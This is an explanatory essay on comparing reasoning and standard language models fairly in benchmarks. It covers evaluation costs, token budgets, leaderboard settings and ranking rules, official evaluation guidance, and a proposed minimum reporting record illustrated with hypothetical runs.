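Drawing these curves is expensive. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, Artificial Analysis used 44 million tokens and spent $2,767 to run o1, a reasoning model, on seven benchmarks in early 2025, compared with 5.5 million tokens and $109 for GPT-4o. o1 used 8 times as many tokens and cost 25 times as much.

In November 2025, K2 Thinking used 140 million tokens on the company's test suite, a record at the time and about twice as many as GPT-5. Testing GPT-5 at high effort still cost 2.5 times as much, because Moonshot charged so little per token for K2 Thinking. DeepSeek V3.2 cost about a ninth as much to test as K2 Thinking.

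By 2026, a full test of Claude Opus 4.8 cost more than $4,000, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. A curve costs more because the test has to be repeated at each budget. Testing Astra at five effort levels generated 141 million output tokens, which would cost about $7,000 at OpenAI's price of $50 per million. Running every question 16 times to reduce noise would raise that to more than $110,000. Few universities or small companies can pay this for one model, so they have to rely on the developers' own figures or test at fewer budgets.

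### Does a common budget suit either model?

The main objection to budget matching is that a common budget may not suit the intended use of either model. A small budget cuts off the reasoning model, and a standard model can't use a large budget.

In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason in fewer tokens and reported that these could beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at a matched reasoning length. Their best version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 68.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.4% for Gemini. On AIME 2025, Gemini scored 10.0% and a trillion-parameter Kimi model scored zero.

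The Kimi model averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME, which suggests that every response hit a limit of that size. Moonshot had allowed K2 Thinking 96,000 thinking tokens on the same contest. The token budgets were also unequal. Zeng and colleagues gave their own models up to 8,192 tokens, and the small Qwen averaged 3,276 on AIME, compared with Gemini's 2,020. The result shows that the small model is efficient, but it is poor evidence that the model is better than Gemini at mathematics.

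This is a good argument against choosing one arbitrary budget, but it is weaker against a curve, which can include each model's recommended setting along with smaller and larger budgets. At each budget, the tester can also use whichever setting works best for each model, including low effort or no thinking. This avoids cutting off a reasoning model's chain of thought halfway through or requiring a standard model to fill a budget it can't use.

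Some users also have a tight budget, and Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider it legitimate to measure a model's ability to answer within one.

High-budget results matter even to people who can't afford those budgets today. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, says that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the case. That range is much wider than Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, but on either estimate, a score that costs $100 per question now could cost $20 or less within a year. Readers who see only low-budget tests would have little warning of what many people will soon be able to do.

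A buyer can use their own limit as the budget for comparing models. Someone who needs an answer to start within five seconds can use GPT-6 Astra only at low effort, where it scores 43, and should compare it with other models that start as quickly. If the buyer can wait four minutes, they can use max effort and compare Astra's score of 57 with the best score any rival reaches in that time.

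## How do leaderboards and evaluators separate the two, and what should a report state?

Most buyers use public leaderboards instead of running their own tests. Leaderboard operators choose each model's settings and which models to compare, so two leaderboards can measure different things and rank the same models differently without either being wrong.

### Different settings for each kind of model

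Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out the rules for the firm's main index as of November 2026. The index combines nine benchmarks in knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. The firm uses different settings for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

| | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 0.6, unless the developer recommends another |
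| Output limit | 16,384 tokens, or less if the model allows less | The maximum the developer discloses for that model |

The firm's first stated principle is that it evaluates all models "under identical conditions", including temperature. Its settings contradict this, because reasoning and standard models run at different temperatures, and two reasoning models can have different output limits. The prompts and the marking stay the same.

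The settings make more sense than the slogan. At temperature 0 with a limit of 16,384 tokens, many reasoning models would get stuck in loops or run out of tokens. The limit should rarely matter for standard models, since it is twice what the Kimi Team allowed in most of its tests.

Temperature 0 is harder to defend because repeated runs at that setting add little information about a standard model. The firm runs some benchmarks three or five times and averages the attempts. It calls the result pass@1, but it is an Avg@k score.

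The rules also affect hybrid models. If a hybrid has one entry with thinking on and another with thinking off, the gap between their scores may partly reflect different temperatures and output limits.

### Which models compete with each other?

Artificial Analysis' page for each model rates it as cheap or expensive, and fast or slow, relative to a comparison group. According to its *Mistral Large 3* page, the firm compares non-reasoning models only with each other, but reasoning models with both kinds. It also compares open models only with others of similar size, and closed models only with models in the same price range.

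The one-sided rule can make a weaker model look better. Suppose three reasoning models score 60, 50 and 40, and three standard models score 30, 25 and 20. The standard model with 30 points ranks first of the three standard models, while the reasoning model with 40 points ranks third of all six models, so anyone comparing only their ranks would choose the standard model.

The rule can make a standard model look slow even when it is much faster than a reasoning model. Mistral Large 3 takes 5.71 seconds to start its answer, which the firm places at the higher end for open non-reasoning models of similar size, where the median is 3.13 seconds. GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model, takes 37 seconds at high effort.

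The rule suits buyers who are considering a reasoning model and want to know whether a standard one would do, and buyers who have already ruled out reasoning models. It is least useful to someone who hasn't decided which kind to use and is looking at a standard model's page, because that page leaves out reasoning models.

### One model with several entries

Artificial Analysis lists effort levels separately, as it did with the five entries for Claude Opus 5. In July 2026, it added a low-effort entry for Kimi K3, two weeks after the model came out with its effort fixed at the maximum. In early November, it added Gemini 4 Carbon at "Low" and "Medium" on consecutive days. Separate entries show readers how much a score depends on effort, but they also let one model take several places in the ranking.

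Listing a model once per effort level pushes other models down a ranking, even when effort can't affect the score. In the openness ranking in Artificial Analysis' *All indexes*, K2-V2, from the Institute of Foundation Models and unrelated to Kimi K2, is 9th, 12th and 13th at high, low and medium effort. All three entries score 89 because they are the same model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is 15th with a score of 83, but it would be 13th if K2-V2 had only one entry.

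If a leaderboard ranks models by ability and lists each effort level separately, a model with five levels can push a rival down five places. A developer who reports a rank from such a leaderboard should say whether the rank counts each model once.

### Rankings that mix both kinds

Epoch AI ranks reasoning and non-reasoning models on a single index, with one score for each model. The ranking shows how capable the best models are and how quickly they improve. It has no column for reasoning effort, so readers can't tell from the list which setting produced a score.

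Epoch separates reasoning from non-reasoning models only for its trend lines. It counts models released after GPT-4.5 as reasoning models, along with seven earlier ones, including o1, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This rule puts both versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B that Alibaba released on 25 July 2025 in the reasoning group, although one is for thinking and the other for direct answers. The thinking version scores 144.8 and the direct version 139.0, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. The rule is good enough for a trend based on record-setting models, but not for choosing between the two versions.

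LMArena's rankings also mix reasoning and standard models. Mistral's second place among open non-reasoning models came from filtering this kind of joint ranking. LMArena has separate rankings for subjects such as mathematics and coding, which is close to Lambert's proposal to separate tasks instead of models. All of these rankings are based on users' votes, so they measure which answers people prefer for a given kind of request, and the preferred answer isn't always correct.

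A third joint ranking, from the University of Hong Kong, is in *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). It covers 14 reasoning models, 20 general-purpose models and two "unified" systems, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Thirty-eight postgraduates marked the answers for accuracy, logic and conciseness. The overall score averages the scores for basic logic and "contextual" reasoning, which covers common sense, academic subjects, decisions under uncertainty and ethics.

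The ranking compares how well products reason in Chinese when used as a customer would use them. GPT-5 came second with 91.5 points, losing some points because it selected its fast mode for hard questions. This is fair in a product ranking because customers would get the same errors.

The joint list also shows that ByteDance's general-purpose Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 90.5, one point more than R1, a comparison that separate tables would hide. Doubao was also the fourth fastest model and the third cheapest, while R1 took 128 seconds per question on average.

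Jiang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lead only slightly in basic logic and by much more in contextual reasoning, but averages of their published scores show a larger lead in basic logic.

| | Basic logic | Contextual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 14 reasoning models | 86.3 | 82.6 |
| 20 general-purpose models | 79.7 | 81.7 |
| Gap | 6.6 | 0.9 |

The labels explain part of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hybrid model that the researchers classed as general-purpose, scored highest in contextual reasoning. It wrote about 35 tokens per input token, more than R1's 31, so it almost certainly had thinking on. Moving it to the reasoning group widens the contextual reasoning gap to 2.0 points, still far below the gap in basic logic. The paper doesn't report the temperature, output limit or number of attempts, so readers can't judge how much of these differences is due to chance.

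### Both modes in one table

The *LLM Benchmarking Project*, run by the search engine company Kagi, puts thinking and non-thinking versions of the same model in one table, with the cost, time and tokens for each. The current version has 116 tasks, many of them puzzles designed to trick a model into a familiar wrong answer. Buyers can use the table to see what they would gain by choosing the thinking version and what it would cost. These are four of the pairs.

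| Model | Score without "thinking" label | Score with label | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 44.8% | 75.0% | 43,774 | 213,176 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.4% | 83.6% | 32,038 | 163,617 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.6% | 60.0% | 30,594 | 66,976 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | 91.4% | 67,320 | 74,969 |

The last pair shows why a label isn't enough. Users can't turn thinking off in Claude Fable 5, so the version without the label probably used thinking as well. The two versions wrote almost the same number of tokens, and their scores differ by only three tasks.

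Some of the token counts are also doubtful. Kagi lists 6,282 tokens and a cost of $7.10 for GPT-5, which would be more than $1,100 per million tokens. The cost probably includes hidden thinking that the token count leaves out.

Kagi also found that Kimi K2 did worse when a prompt asked for something like a one-word answer, which seemed to stop it from reasoning. This fits with K2's training to reason in the answer itself. A model with a separate thinking stage can reason first and then give one word. Using the same prompt for every model can therefore disadvantage standard models, just as using the same output limit can disadvantage reasoning models.

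### What official bodies advise

Governments have mostly published voluntary advice on these settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the joint advice of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan.

The network says evaluators should always mark every model's answers in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator measuring what a model can do may need to adjust the settings to suit it. By this standard, evaluators can use different settings for reasoning and standard models if they explain the purpose.

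The network asks evaluators to:

- report the effort level next to the results
- document and justify the temperature, top-p and top-k
- name the provider that ran the model, because providers can differ in numerical precision and in how much text they accept
- state the number of attempts and how they combined them
- keep a record of the settings they tried and rejected

It also warns that responses can vary even at temperature 0, for example because of how a provider groups requests.

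The network suggests tuning settings on 70–80% of the questions and reporting the score on the other 20–30%, so that evaluators don't tune on the final test. It calls this split a rule of thumb, and it doesn't work for small benchmarks. A 30-question AIME would leave only six to nine questions for the reported score, with a standard error of at least 17 points at 50% accuracy. Tuning on an earlier year's contest avoids this problem. The network refers evaluators to the UK AI Security Institute for more detail on tuning.

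In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its own draft, also voluntary. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft's principles include comparability between models and control of costs, since higher reasoning effort can inflate performance. Under the draft, reports should also include confidence intervals or standard errors.

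In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, NIST's AI evaluation centre, CAISI, notes that its own SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, the surrounding software and the token budget. CAISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step cyberattack with a limit of 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Because CAISI states the limit, another tester can repeat the comparison or check whether a larger budget changes it.

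*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives a shorter list. It proposes that evaluators state at least the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. The settings it mentions as examples are temperature and prompts, not effort levels. It also recommends confidence intervals in almost all evaluations.

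In *Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, NVIDIA recommends generation settings for several reasoning models and asks developers to publish such settings in the model card, the document that accompanies a release.

### What evaluators leave out

Most published results fall well short of this advice. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It checked whether they reported basic settings such as temperature, top-p, output limit and reasoning mode, and found at least one missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure.

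Where developers and outside testers had both reported on the same thing, developers filled in 0.0% of the settings fields and outside testers filled in 16.6%. The data come from a shared database, so some of the missing settings may be in documents that nobody has copied into it, where readers who rely on the database can't find them.

Outsiders also rarely check scores. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

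Reuel and colleagues also compared earlier reporting systems. They classified HELM, Stanford University's evaluation framework, as only partly covering the reporting of results and the recording of test runs.

Even a careful tester may not know which settings a model used. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model they tested, but two OpenAI models accept only 1.0, and Kimi K2.5's temperature is also fixed. The researchers reached the models through a service that doesn't report the temperature it applied, so these three may not have run at 0.5. A report should therefore distinguish the settings a tester requested from those the model used.

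### A minimum record

Eight entries would let readers judge most comparisons between reasoning and standard models.

| Entry | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, the test date and the provider |
| Mode and effort | Thinking on, off or left to the model, and the effort level or thinking budget |
| Temperature and top-p | The values used, or "requested" if the tester can't confirm them |
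| Output limit | The maximum number of tokens, thinking included |
| Share truncated | The percentage of responses that reached the limit |
| Attempts and aggregation | Attempts per question, and whether the score is an average, a vote or a selection |
| Tokens and cost | The average per attempt, including hidden thinking |
| Exclusions | Which obvious rivals are missing, and why |

Most of these entries follow what the groups above recommend or do. The network asks for the version, effort level, sampling settings and number of attempts. Reuel and colleagues add the output limit, and Artificial Analysis publishes tokens and cost.

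The network's list of settings omits the share of responses that were truncated, but readers need it to interpret a low score. The entry on exclusions extends ISED's request for a stated purpose. A developer who states a table's purpose can usually explain in one more sentence why a model was left out.

The record assumes that the report also names the benchmark version, the prompt and any tools.

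### Two hypothetical runs

Suppose a developer tests a hypothetical hybrid model, Example-1, twice on the same 200 questions, with the same prompt and marking and no tools. Output tokens cost $2 per million.

| Entry | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Example-1, October 2026, developer's own service | Same |
| Mode and effort | Thinking off | Thinking on, high effort |
| Temperature and top-p | 0.7 and 0.8 | 1.0 and 0.95 |
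| Output limit | 16,384 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
| Share truncated | 0.5% | 6% |
| Attempts and aggregation | 4 per question, averaged | Same |
| Tokens and output cost | 900 tokens, 0.18 cents | 12,000 tokens, 2.4 cents |
| Exclusions | One rival, because its thinking can't be turned off | None |
| **Score** | **52%** | **71%** |

A buyer can conclude that Example-1 is more accurate with the settings in Run B. The 19-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance, because even with only one attempt per question, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.8 points if the two runs were independent.

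Truncation doesn't change this conclusion either. If higher limits left the finished answers unchanged, Run A could score at most 52.5% and Run B at most 77%. Run B would still lead by at least 18.5 points.

The developer can't claim that thinking added 19 points, because the temperature, top-p and output limit changed too.

The record also shows that the extra accuracy costs more. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the score gives about 0.35 cents per correct answer in Run A and 3.4 cents in Run B. These figures don't show which mode would score higher on an equal budget. For the price of one attempt in Run B's mode, the model could make 13 in Run A's and submit the most common answer, but nobody has tested that.

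Comparisons with other companies' models also depend on those companies' records. The table shows four invented results on the same 200 questions, with the same prompt and marking.

| Rival's result | Fair comparison |
|---|---|
| Standard model, limit of 8,192 tokens, 0.3% truncated, average of 4 attempts | Run A. The limits differ, but neither cut off many responses. |
| Reasoning model, limit of 16,384 tokens, 40% truncated, average of 4 attempts | Run B, but only at these limits. With more room, the rival could gain up to 40 points. |
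| Reasoning model, vote of 64 attempts | Neither run, because both report average accuracy. |
| Hybrid model, mode and effort not stated | Neither run, because the rival may or may not have been thinking. |

The entry on exclusions limits what the developer can advertise. If Run A beat every other model in its table, the developer could claim the highest score only among the models it tested with thinking off, because the missing rival might have done better.
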